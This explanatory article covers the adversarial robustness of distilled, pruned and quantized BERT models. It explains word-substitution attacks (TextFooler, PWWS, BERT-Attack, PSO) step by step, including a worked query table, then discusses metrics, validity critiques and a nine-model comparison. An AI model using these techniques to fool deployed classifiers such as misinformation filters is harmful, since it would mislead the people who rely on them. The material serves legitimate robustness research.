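# Adversarial robustness of distilled, pruned and quantized language models

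## What compressed language models are and why their robustness is tested separately

A compressed language model is a version of an existing model that is smaller or takes less computation to run. Engineers compress models that are too large or too slow to run where they are needed, such as on a phone. They usually judge the result by its accuracy on ordinary test data, which typically falls by only a few percentage points. Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to inputs that someone has altered or chosen to make it give wrong answers. Researchers test it separately because a model can lose much of this resistance while its ordinary test score hardly changes.

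### BERT and its test tasks

Most of the evidence concerns BERT and its descendants. BERT, short for "Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers", is a neural network from Google introduced by Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018). A transformer is a neural network of stacked layers, each of which uses attention to let the representation of a word draw on the words around it. "Bidirectional" means that BERT uses the words on both sides of a position, whereas OpenAI's GPT of the same period used only the words to the left. BERT-base, the version that researchers usually compress, has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

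Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network learns from unlabelled text, which for BERT was 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. The procedure picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, hides most of them, and adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions of the originals from the surrounding text. The network also learns to judge whether one sentence followed another in the source. Pretraining is not specific to film reviews, duplicate questions or any other particular use.

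Fine-tuning adapts the general network to one task. The engineer adds a single output layer, with one output per possible answer, and continues training on labelled examples of the task. This changes all the weights, including the pretrained ones, so a BERT fine-tuned for sentiment and a BERT fine-tuned for matching questions are different models with a common starting point. Fine-tuning takes little compute. Devlin and colleagues reported that any result in their paper could be replicated from the pretrained weights in at most an hour on one of Google's TPU machines. The separate stages matter for compression because it can take place during pretraining, during fine-tuning or after both.

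*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine existing English datasets into one benchmark for comparing models across tasks. It gives a score for each task and an average over all nine. Three of these datasets appear throughout research on compressed models.

MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus, is the most important of them. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced its 433,000 sentence pairs. The model receives a premise and a hypothesis and has to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Paid annotators wrote the hypotheses. Given a premise from a source such as a government report, a travel guide or a telephone call, each wrote one sentence that had to be true, one that might be true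 and one that had to be false. For example, the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" is paired with the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy", which is labeled neutral because the speaker may eat dairy for some other reason. The three labels are about equally common, so guessing gets roughly a third right. An individual annotator's label matched the majority label 88.7% of the time, so scores in the mid-80s are not far from what one careful person would get.

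SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, consists of sentences from film reviews, which the model labels as positive or negative. It has 67,000 training examples. QQP, the Quora Question Pairs dataset, has 364,000 training pairs of questions from the question-and-answer site Quora, and the model decides whether the two questions in each pair mean the same thing. Since 63% of the pairs are not duplicates, a model that always answers "no" is 63% accurate.

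### Three ways to shrink a model

In distillation, a small model, the student, learns from a larger one, the teacher. The student is trained to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible answer, whereas ordinary training would give it only the correct one. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*. When BERT is asked for the missing last word of "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful", it puts high probability on "day" and "life" and a little on "future", "story" and "world". These smaller probabilities carry information that a single correct word does not. DistilBERT, the student they trained this way at the company Hugging Face, has 6 layers and 66 million parameters, compared with 12 layers and 110 million parameters for BERT-base. Its layers began as copies of every other layer of the teacher. It was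 distilled during pretraining, and users can then fine-tune it for a task just as they would BERT.

Pruning deletes parts of a network that seem to contribute little. Magnitude pruning removes the individual weights closest to zero, usually in steps during fine-tuning, until the model reaches a chosen sparsity (the share of weights removed). Structured pruning removes whole components. In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) removed 28 of BERT-base's 144 attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention. At 40% sparsity, BERT-base keeps about 65 million weights, almost exactly as many as DistilBERT, but they are spread over 12 layers and result from a quite different procedure.

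Quantization keeps every weight but stores each with fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the storage for BERT-base from about 440 megabytes to 110. An engineer can quantize a trained model (post-training quantization) or simulate the lower precision during training so that the weights adapt to it (quantization-aware training). Researchers often call the original model the teacher in pruning and quantization as well, even though the compressed model does not learn by imitating it.

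### What a preserved score leaves out

Sanh and colleagues described DistilBERT as 40% smaller than BERT-base and 60% faster, with 97% of its language understanding. The 97% is the ratio of the two models' average scores on the GLUE development sets, 77.0 for DistilBERT and 79.5 for BERT-base. The losses vary a good deal by task. DistilBERT scored 1.4 points below BERT-base on SST-2, 1.1 below on QQP and 4.5 below on MNLI. On RTE, an entailment task with only 2,500 training examples, it scored 59.9 against BERT-base's 69.3.

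A later comparison on MNLI found a smaller gap. In *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned both models and submitted them to the GLUE test server, whose labels are private. BERT-base scored 84.5 and DistilBERT 82.4 on the part of the test whose genres also appear in the training data. Pruning can reduce accuracy even less. Du and colleagues removed 60% of BERT-base's weights and lost 0.8 points on MNLI. Compression researchers mean results like these when they say a method "preserves accuracy", and for many purposes these results are good.

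Accuracy scores, however, are a poor measure of whether the small model behaves like the large one. Xu and colleagues also counted how often each compressed model gave the same label as its teacher, right or wrong. DistilBERT agreed with BERT on 88.9% of the MNLI test inputs. They therefore disagreed on about one input in nine, a rate roughly five times the difference in their accuracy. Some of the student's new mistakes are offset in its accuracy score by inputs that it gets right and the teacher gets wrong. For a company that develops with the large model and ships the small one, these disagreements matter as well as average accuracy.

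The ordinary score does not measure robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong, although a human reader would still give the original answer. In an image, the pixels can be changed too faintly for a person to notice. A change to a sentence is always visible, so Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, require that it keep the meaning. The model's answer must change while the measured similarity between the old and new text stays above a set threshold.

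One of their attacks, for example, targeted a BERT model fine-tuned on SNLI, an older dataset of the same form as MNLI whose premises are image captions. One caption reads "A child with wet hair is holding a butterfly decorated beach ball", and the hypothesis is "The child is at the beach." The correct label is neutral, since a child can hold a beach ball in a garden. The attack changed the hypothesis to "The youngster is at the shore." The correct label was still neutral, but BERT's answer changed.

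Now suppose that two models both correctly label the original pair neutral, one with 95% probability and the other with 55%, and that both put the rest on entailment. If replacing a few words with near-synonyms moves twenty points of probability from neutral to entailment, the first model is still right and the second is wrong. Over a whole test set, two models can therefore have identical clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs they classify correctly, and very different accuracy after an attack. This is because clean accuracy does not measure how much probability a model puts on the correct label.

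Full-size BERT is also vulnerable to adversarial attacks. When Jin and colleagues attacked a BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, its accuracy fell from 85.1% to 9.6%, with about 15% of the words changed on average. Some of these failures are not clear-cut because some substitutions change the meaning. In a sample from SNLI, human raters gave the original and altered sentences the same label 85% of the time. But the drop in accuracy is far too large for changes in meaning to explain it. Compression therefore starts from a model that an attacker can already fool on most inputs, and the question is whether the smaller model is even more vulnerable.

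Clean accuracy can't serve as a rough proxy for robustness either. Jin and colleagues found that the more accurate of their text classifiers were generally harder to attack. But when Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared 18 image classifiers in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, they found that, among those with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness, the more accurate ones were less robust.

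Deliberate attacks are only one way to expose weaknesses that ordinary testing misses. Test data normally come from the same source as the training data, so a model can do well on them by relying on a shortcut, a surface pattern such as word overlap that happens to predict the label there. A challenge set is a fixed collection of examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Models can also do worse on ordinary text from a new source. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained sentiment models on short reviews by film critics and tested them on long reviews by the public, and vice versa. They found that distillation could reduce robustness to the change, and warned that testing compressed versions of BERT only on familiar data might "mask downstream costs".

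### Size or training

The suspicion that small networks are easier to fool came from research on images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took a simple network that recognises handwritten digits and kept doubling its size. With ordinary training on unaltered images, the larger versions better resisted attacks that shift all the pixels in a single step. When trained on strong adversarial examples instead, the smallest networks gave the same answer to every image. If the same held for language, small models would be easier to fool, and adversarial training, the standard defence, would work less well on them.

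Other image studies found no simple link between a network's size and its robustness. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which concerns networks that label every pixel of a scene, discusses what the digit result would mean for lightweight models in embedded devices. In its own measurements, however, attacks harmed a 1.5-megabyte network about as much as a 512.6-megabyte one. Su and colleagues concluded that a network's architecture matters more than its size. One of the smallest networks they tested, with about 1.5 million parameters, was among the most vulnerable, and deeper networks did slightly better than shallower ones of the same family. But the most robust was AlexNet, an old design with only 8 layers and 60 million parameters. In their work on BERT, Xu and colleagues cited that study as showing that small image networks are more vulnerable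 than large ones, which is a firmer conclusion than the study draws.

Attack tests on compressed BERT models began to appear in 2021. *RoSearch* (2021) reported that attacks harmed distilled students more than their teacher, although the teacher was not robust either. Xu and colleagues tested nine compressed versions of BERT with the same word-substitution attack, an automatic search that swaps words for near-synonyms until the model's answer changes. Du and colleagues found that distilled and pruned models did worse than BERT on challenge sets despite similar scores on ordinary data.

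This work and later studies ask whether compression reduces robustness and, if it does, whether the cause is the model's smaller size or the way it was trained. The second question is hard to settle because most methods change both. DistilBERT has fewer weights than BERT-base and also learned from different targets, so either could explain a weakness. Researchers can separate the two by comparing a distilled model with one of equal size that has had ordinary training, as Du and colleagues did with six-layer versions of BERT. Quantization offers another check because it doesn't change the number of weights. If a quantized model resists attacks better or worse than its teacher, the weight count cannot be the reason. An early hint that size is not the only factor came from Hendrycks and colleagues, who found that larger versions of BERT handled text from new sources no better than smaller ones,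 even though distillation did harm robustness.

Whether small size or training is to blame also determines what a developer can do about the problem. If size is the cause, only a larger model will help, but if training is the cause, a better training method may fix it. The sources disagree about how much robustness a student can gain from a robust teacher. *RoSearch* describes an experiment that used BERT as the teacher after adversarial training, which is fine-tuning on altered examples. Hardly any of the added robustness reached the students. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a robust teacher can pass on part of its robustness "if the procedure is configured appropriately". That condition leaves much open, since a student trained only to match its teacher on unaltered text will not necessarily match it on altered text.

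## How word-substitution attacks work and what their scores mean

TextFooler, the program Jin and colleagues used to produce the beach-ball example above, is the usual word-substitution attack in studies of compressed BERT models. It starts from a text that the target model classifies correctly. It has no access to the model's weights and only sends the model texts and receives the predicted label and the probability of each label.

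### TextFooler step by step

The program first ranks the words by deleting each one in turn, querying the model with the shortened text and recording how far the probability of the correct label falls. If a deletion changes the model's answer, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability to that word's score. It then removes stop words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to break the grammar, and sorts the rest from highest score to lowest. Against a BERT fine-tuned on film reviews, TextFooler cut accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues instead chose the words at random and changed the same share of them, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

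For the top-ranked word, TextFooler collects up to 50 candidate replacements using word vectors, which represent words as points in space, with related words close together. The vectors are "counter-fitted", meaning that synonyms were moved closer together and antonyms further apart. Each candidate must meet a minimum cosine similarity to the original word, a measure that reaches 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Jin and colleagues give this minimum as 0.7, although later studies that reran the attack list it as 0.5.

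TextFooler then filters the candidates twice. It first keeps only those with the same part of speech as the original word. It then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence, compares the old and new text using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a passage into one vector, and discards the candidate if the similarity falls below a threshold. Only the remaining texts go to the model. If any of them change the answer, TextFooler returns the one most similar to the original. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that most lowers the probability of the correct label and moves to the next word on the list. The attack fails if the list runs out.

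Take the short review "a warm and funny film", whose correct label is positive. The candidates and all the probabilities below are invented.

| Query | Text sent to the model | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a warm and funny film | 0.90 |
| 2 | warm and funny film | 0.90 |
| 3 | a and funny film | 0.78 |
| 4 | a warm funny film | 0.89 |
| 5 | a warm and film | 0.60 |
| 6 | a warm and funny | 0.88 |
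| 7 | a warm and amusing film | 0.84 |
| 8 | a warm and comical film | 0.66 |
| 9 | a warm and laughable film | 0.55 |
| 10 | a hot and laughable film | 0.52 |
| 11 | a tepid and laughable film | 0.31 |
| 12 | a cordial and laughable film | 0.46 |

Queries 2 to 6 give "funny" a score of 0.30, "warm" 0.12 and "film" 0.02, and the other two words are stop words. The part-of-speech filter removes "joke" from the candidates for "funny", and the sentence filter removes "strange". None of the other three brings the probability below one half, so TextFooler keeps "laughable" and moves on to "warm". Both "tepid" and "cordial" now change the prediction to negative. If the sentence encoder puts "cordial" closer to the original, the attack returns "a cordial and laughable film" after 12 queries, with two of the five words changed. The text passed every filter, yet a person might well read it as an unfavourable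 review.

### PWWS, BERT-Attack and PSO

Other attacks differ mainly in where they get their candidates, how strictly they check them and how they search. PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) takes its candidates from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, and applies no further similarity check. It orders the words by combining each one's importance with how much its best synonym lowers the model's confidence in the correct label.

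BERT was pretrained to predict words from their context, and BERT-Attack uses that ability to collect 48 candidate replacements for a word. The candidates fit the context but may not keep the original meaning. The attack requires a sentence similarity of only 0.2, compared with about 0.88 in TextFooler, and may change up to 40% of the words. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) reports cutting BERT's accuracy on MNLI to 11.9% by changing 7.9% of the words, about half the share that TextFooler changed.

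PSO (particle swarm optimization) replaces the one-word-at-a-time search with a population of altered sentences, and repeatedly moves each one towards the most damaging versions found so far. It takes its candidate substitutes from HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into basic units, so that words with the same units can replace each other. Searching with a population can find examples that a greedy search misses, but it needs many more queries. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, measured this trade-off with a different population method, a genetic algorithm. With identical limits on the substitutions, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 95.0% of film reviews using about 3,226 queries per text, while TextFooler's search succeeded on 91.1% using 77.

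### Four measures and their gaps

Suppose a model classifies C of N test texts correctly, and an attack changes its answer on S of those C. Clean accuracy is C / N. Attack studies report up to four more numbers.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| After-attack accuracy | (C − S) / N |
| Attack success rate | S / C |
| Number of queries | total queries / C |
| Share of words changed | words changed / words in the text, averaged over the S successful attacks |

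After-attack accuracy therefore equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate. If an attack succeeds 80% of the time against two models with clean accuracies of 90% and 80%, their after-attack accuracies are 18% and 16%. The two-point gap comes entirely from the difference in clean accuracy, which matters for compressed models because their clean accuracy is usually a little lower. Comparing success rates removes this effect but can make a weak model look better than it is. If a model gets only the easiest texts right, the attack may have a low success rate even though the model's after-attack accuracy is also low.

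Neither number proves that a model is safe on the texts where the attack failed, since a longer search or a larger list of candidates might have worked. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) found that the success rate of its attack on large language models rose from 8% with one candidate synonym per word to 21% with five. Both numbers also count every changed answer as a success, even if the attack changed the text's meaning. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls the success rate "fundamentally flawed" for that reason.

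The number of queries an attack needs mostly reflects the length of the text, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean that a model is hard to fool. Against BERT, TextFooler needed 78 queries per MNLI pair and 1,134 per long film review. The count also depends on when the search has to stop. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) let their attacks change at most 15% of the words. On AG News, a dataset of news items in four topics, plain BERT kept 9.1% accuracy after 314 queries per text. A BERT with adversarial training kept 59.0% after only 262, probably because failed searches reached the 15% limit early.

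The share of words changed does not measure how much an attack damaged the meaning of a text. Morris and colleagues show a film review that praises a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed three of the review's 13 words, turning the phrase into "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

### Direct, transfer and pooled tests

The same four measures can come from different tests. In a direct attack, the program queries the model being scored, so each model is tested on texts altered specifically for it. This corresponds to an attacker who can use the deployed model freely.

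A transfer attack searches for adversarial texts using one model, the surrogate, and then tests them on another. An attacker might target a small private model this way by using its public teacher as the surrogate. How well the texts transfer depends heavily on the task. Jin and colleagues took texts that had fooled BERT and gave them to two older networks, which still answered about 85% correctly on film reviews but only 55% to 58% on SNLI. *BERT-ATTACK* also found more transfer on entailment than on text classification. Transfer also depends on the attack. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) found that TextFooler's examples transferred worst of the attacks it compared.

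A pooled test combines texts altered to attack several models into one fixed set. *How to Select One Among All?* (Li, Rashid and colleagues, 2021) ran TextFooler against each model it compared, then filtered and combined the results. Its pooled MNLI set for BERT-sized models has 6,000 texts, 1,000 made against each of six models. Each model is therefore tested on 1,000 texts made against itself and 5,000 against the others. Adding a seventh model to the comparison would change the test for all of them.

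Scores from different protocols are not comparable because they measure different things. A direct attack measures how much a search can lower one particular model's accuracy. A transfer attack measures how many of the surrogate's mistakes another model shares, so a model can do well by being unlike the surrogate. Pooled scores mix these two measures in proportions that depend on which other models were included. In *RoSearch*'s SST-2 results, AdaBERT, a student distilled from BERT, scored 7.1% under direct attack and 53.7% on texts found by attacking BERT, although its robustness had not changed. The transfer test also left out every text on which the attack on BERT had failed, so BERT would have scored zero on it.

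Two direct attacks with the same name can also differ. *RoSearch* reports 12.4% for BERT on SST-2 under TextFooler, while Zhang and colleagues, who limit changed words to 15%, report 25.3%. The gap between these scores is more than twice the gap between BERT and AdaBERT in *RoSearch*. Morris and colleagues found the same problem in comparisons of attacks. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than an earlier study had for the genetic algorithm, but the advantage came from looser limits on substitutions. With equal limits, the genetic algorithm did better.

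### The objection that the substitutions change the meaning

In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) argue that these attacks mostly succeed by giving the model bad text. They ran four attacks against BERT on AG News and short Yelp reviews. The fourth was BAE, which also takes its candidates from BERT but requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.936. They asked crowd workers whether individual substitutions preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). For each attack, the workers judged 100 word pairs on their own and another 100 within an 11-word excerpt.

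| Attack | Success rate, AG News / Yelp | Mean rating in context | Substitutions rated above 5 | Estimated share of valid attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85% / 90% | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 65% / 92% | 2.70 | 13% | slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 79% / 93% | 2.55 | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 14% / 32% | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

The last column contains their best-known claim, that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks do not preserve meaning. This is an estimate, since nobody rated whole altered texts. Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every substitution in it has an average rating of at least 5, "somewhat agree". If a single substitution passes with probability q, a text with i substitutions passes with probability q^i, and they average this over the number of substitutions that each attack makes. If q is 24%, a text with two substitutions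 has about a 6% chance of passing, and a text with four has a 0.3% chance. The calculation assumes that substitutions are independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they are not, but think the assumption overstates the share of valid attacks.

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) explains why the ratings are so low. Of 26,600 substitutions that PWWS made on AG News, about 75% used a synonym of the wrong sense of the word, like changing "I highly recommend it" to "I highly urge it". Only 20% matched the sense in the text. On average, 1.2 of the 30 nearest candidates in the counter-fitted vectors were WordNet synonyms in any sense, and BERT's predictions contained even fewer. These counts somewhat understate how many substitutions are acceptable, because two words can be interchangeable in a sentence without WordNet listing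 them as synonyms.

Jin and colleagues had reported much more favourable results for TextFooler. Their judges gave original and altered sentences an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1 on film reviews and 0.86 on SNLI. Raters in *Elephant in the Room* also found TextFooler the best attack overall and its sentences fluent. Part of the disagreement comes from what the judges were asked. Morris and colleagues point out that two sentences differing by a few words look "similar" even when they mean different things. When they asked judges instead whether the changes preserved meaning, TextFooler averaged 3.28 on a five-point scale, close to "not sure".

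A substitution can also change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. "Urge" is a poor replacement for "recommend", but a review containing it is still positive, and a model that now calls it negative has made a real mistake. In *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (Raman, Maini and colleagues, 2023), people answered yes-or-no reading questions that TextFooler had altered successfully. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 85% on unaltered questions, and flagged 29% of the altered texts as manipulated, compared with 6% of the clean ones. The altered texts were harder and often odd, but most still had a recoverable answer. The 96% to 99% figure is therefore good evidence that these attacks break their own rule about preserving meaning, but it does not show that the same share of the model's errors is excusable.

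Hauser and colleagues also tried to show that the attacks work by giving BERT unfamiliar input. The median word that TextFooler inserted into AG News texts had appeared 18 times in the training data, compared with 736 times for the median word it removed. They fine-tuned BERT with extra copies of the training texts in which up to 40% of the words were replaced with random neighbours from the counter-fitted vectors. This reduced TextFooler's success rate on AG News from 85% to 52%. They then added a step that makes eight randomly reworded versions of each incoming text and adds up BERT's outputs. The success rate fell to 3.9%, while clean accuracy dropped by less than a point. But the attack had searched against BERT without this added step, so the 3.9% is closer to a transfer result. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they did not attack the complete system.

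Hauser and colleagues also tested a stricter version of the attack. TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version, so a series of small changes can drift far from the original. When they made it compare with the original text and left the thresholds unchanged, its success rate fell from 85% to 25% on AG News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp. Requiring word similarity of at least 0.8 and sentence similarity of at least 0.9 lowered the rates to 7.5% and 11.1%. Morris and colleagues had already used stricter thresholds, 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, at which people on average agreed that the meaning survived. They also added a grammar checker, and the success rate on MNLI fell from 95.1% to 14.8%. As Hauser and colleagues noted, such strict settings also reject many substitutions that people would accept. The low rates therefore understate what a careful attacker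 could do.

Evaluations since 2025 have also found that word-substitution attacks often change a text's meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) tested an attack that replaces or deletes words. Human judges found that 7% of the altered texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of those texts targeted a model with adversarial training, which probably forced the attack to make more drastic changes. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) applied word attacks to scientific papers that language models were reviewing. In one sentence, TextFooler changed "model" to "paragon" and BERT-Attack changed "implicit" to "explicit". *Confidence Elicitation* nevertheless describes counter-fitted neighbours as vetted synonyms. Rewording is unreliable even without an adversarial search. In *perturber* (2026), a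 large language model judged that 74% of ordinary word-level rewrites kept their meaning.

### Whether a flawed attack can still rank two models

A comparison between two models can still be valid if invalid examples affect both equally, but under direct attack they may not. In *RoSearch*, TextFooler changed 19.3% of the words on average to fool BERT on SST-2, but only 14.0% and 14.7% to fool two students. Each extra substitution makes a text less likely to have kept its meaning, so BERT's recorded failures probably include more invalid examples than the students' do, and removing them would raise BERT's score by more. If so, direct attacks understate the teacher's advantage. The human ratings cannot confirm this because Hauser and colleagues drew all their examples from attacks on full-size BERT.

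Transfer and pooled tests give every model the same texts, but flaws in those texts can still favor some models over others. Jin and colleagues describe a case where the premise mentions a kid running and the attack changes the hypothesis from "a kid is running" to "a girl is running". The correct answer changes from entailment to neutral, but the recorded label stays the same, so a model loses a point if it notices the difference and keeps the point if it doesn't.

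Some evidence suggests that rankings hold up when the attack becomes stricter. Hauser and colleagues compared ordinary BERT with a version they had trained on reworded texts, using five settings of TextFooler. The retrained model was more robust under all five on both datasets, although its lead on AG News shrank from 33 points to 3. However, it had trained on substitutions from the same vectors that TextFooler uses, so it started with an unusually large advantage.

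Rankings are less stable across attacks. Zhang and colleagues compared several defences for BERT on AG News. Under TextFooler, InfoBERT, which trains the model to discard noisy information, kept 65.0% accuracy, and a form of adversarial training called PGD kept 59.0%. Under BERT-Attack, PGD did better, with 62.7% to InfoBERT's 55.0%. On SST-2, a third defence, SMART, beat plain BERT by 7.5 points under TextFooler but by only 0.1 under BERT-Attack. These models are all the same size and share the same pretraining. A teacher and a compressed student could easily differ more than they do in which substitutions they handle badly, so a gap of a few points under a single attack is weak evidence that either one is more robust.

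## Nine compressed versions of BERT under the same attack

Xu and colleagues published their comparison of compression methods in November 2021. They fine-tuned one BERT-base model on MNLI as the teacher, assembled nine compressed models for the same task, ran TextFooler directly against all ten, and reported results over three runs.

### How the nine models differ

Six of the compressed models have six layers and run about twice as fast as the teacher. The simplest, truncation with fine-tuning, keeps the teacher's bottom six layers and trains them further on the correct MNLI labels. Pure distillation starts from the same six layers but trains them only to match the teacher's probabilities. BERT-PKD, short for "patient knowledge distillation", also starts there but is trained to match the teacher's internal states as well as its outputs. DistilBERT and TinyBERT are students that other researchers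 had already distilled during pretraining, TinyBERT layer by layer. Xu and colleagues only fine-tuned these two on MNLI.

The last six-layer model, BERT-of-Theseus, is named after the ship whose parts are replaced one at a time. In *BERT-of-Theseus*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) divided BERT's 12 layers into six pairs and gave each pair a one-layer substitute. During training, they replaced randomly chosen pairs with their substitutes, gradually raising the replacement rate to 100%, and updated only the substitutes' weights. They then trained the substitutes together without the original layers. Both stages use only correct labels as targets, so nothing explicitly rewards copying the teacher's answers. Several of the method's inventors also ran the 2021 comparison.

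The other three models keep all 12 layers. For head pruning, Xu and colleagues used the method from *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019). Michel and colleagues give each attention head a multiplier, which is 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off, and measure how much the model's training error changes when the multiplier changes slightly. They average the size of this change over many examples and remove the heads with the smallest averages first. On MNLI they could remove about 40% of BERT's heads with no noticeable loss of accuracy, but accuracy dropped sharply after that. Xu and colleagues removed 45%, or about 65 of the 144 heads, and did not retrain the model.

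The two quantized models use the 8-bit scheme from *Q8BERT* (Zafrir, Boudoukh and colleagues, 2019), which was developed at Intel. The scheme multiplies each weight by 127, divides by the largest absolute weight in the same matrix, and rounds to a whole number. If the largest weight is 0.5, a weight of 0.1 becomes 25.4 and rounds to 25, which stands for about 0.098. The scheme also rounds the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Xu and colleagues applied post-training quantization to the finished teacher, but started quantization-aware training from the pretrained BERT-base.

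### Scores before and after the attack

Clean accuracy below is for the part of the MNLI test whose genres also appear in the training data.

| Model | Layers | Clean accuracy (%) | After-attack accuracy (%) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (BERT-base) | 12 | 84.5 | 8.1 | 89.6 |
| Truncation with fine-tuning | 6 | 81.1 | 4.4 | 78.0 |
| Pure distillation | 6 | 81.1 | 6.2 | 80.1 |
| BERT-PKD | 6 | 81.3 | 6.4 | 81.9 |
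| DistilBERT | 6 | 82.4 | 5.9 | 80.8 |
| TinyBERT | 6 | 82.7 | 6.7 | 82.1 |
| BERT-of-Theseus | 6 | 81.8 | 8.3 | 89.7 |
| Head pruning | 12 | 80.9 | 9.1 | 90.5 |
| Quantization-aware training | 12 | 83.4 | 6.8 | 82.7 |
| Post-training quantization | 12 | 80.7 | 40.2 | 91.6 |

Six of the nine compressed models kept less accuracy under attack than the teacher. BERT-of-Theseus and head pruning matched or slightly exceeded it, and post-training quantization kept about five times as much as the teacher. Clean accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy under attack. The post-training quantized model had the lowest clean accuracy of the nine and by far the highest accuracy under attack, while the model with quantization-aware training had the highest clean accuracy but kept less accuracy under attack than the teacher. Xu and colleagues suggest that rounding a finished model may have a regularizing effect,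 undoing some overfitting to the training data, but they did not test this.

The truncated and purely distilled six-layer models started from identical weights and reached the same clean accuracy of 81.1%, but under attack the distilled model's accuracy was 6.2% and the truncated model's was 4.4%. Learning from the teacher's probabilities recovered about half of the robustness that truncation lost. The four distilled models are within a percentage point of each other, and Xu and colleagues found no significant difference between distilling during pretraining and distilling on the task itself.

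The query counts add little. TextFooler failed on about half of the texts that the post-training quantized model had classified correctly, yet it used only two more queries per text than against the teacher.

### The floor effect

Every model except the post-training quantized one ended with less than 10% accuracy. This creates a floor effect, in which scores are so close to zero that there is little room for differences to show. To illustrate this with the scores for the teacher and DistilBERT, suppose that each model faces the same 1,000 inputs.

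| | Teacher | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 845 | 824 |
| Correct after the attack | 81 | 59 |
| Answers changed by the attack | 764 | 765 |
| Attack success rate | 90.4% | 92.8% |

The attack changes almost exactly the same number of answers in DistilBERT and its teacher. DistilBERT's after-attack accuracy is 2.2 points lower, which amounts to 27% fewer surviving answers. Only a small part of this gap comes from its lower clean accuracy. If the attack had succeeded against DistilBERT at the teacher's rate, 79 answers would have survived instead of 59.

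This calculation is only illustrative, because the clean scores and the scores under attack may cover different texts. The clean scores come from the GLUE server, whose labels are private, while TextFooler requires the correct label of every text it attacks. Xu and colleagues do not state where they got those labels or how many texts they attacked.

The teacher scores so low under attack that a compressed model with no resistance left would score only 8.1 points below it. Jin and colleagues met the same limit when they attacked BERT and two older networks on MNLI. One of the older networks, InferSent, had a clean accuracy of 70.9% against BERT's 85.1%. After the attack they scored 6.7% and 9.6%, so the gap shrank from 14 points to three. The 2.2-point gap between the teacher and DistilBERT is nearly as large, although DistilBERT is a far better model than InferSent.

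Small gaps near the floor can also be due to chance. The three runs differed by only 0.1 or 0.2 points, but that spread does not include variation from the choice of test texts. If Xu and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts, as Jin and colleagues did, a score of 8.1% would have a standard error of about 0.9 points. Chance would then be unlikely to explain truncation's deficit of 3.7 points, but it could explain head pruning's one-point advantage over the teacher. Neither problem affects the result for post-training quantization, which is 32 points above the teacher's.

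### Loyalty to the teacher

Xu and colleagues also measured how closely each compressed model reproduced its teacher's behavior, partly because a small model that makes different mistakes can introduce biases that nobody checked for. They defined label loyalty as the share of inputs on which the compressed model and its teacher give the same label, right or wrong.

Probability loyalty compares the full set of probabilities. Let P be the teacher's probabilities for the possible labels, Q the student's, and M the average of the two. Then

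Probability loyalty = 1 − √D, where D = ½ Σ P log(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q / M)

and each sum runs over the labels. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose the teacher puts 95% on "neutral" and 5% on "entailment", while the student puts 55% and 45%. M is then 75% and 25%, D is about 0.17 with logarithms to base 2, and probability loyalty is 0.59. Label loyalty would count this input as perfect agreement, although the student is much closer to changing its answer.

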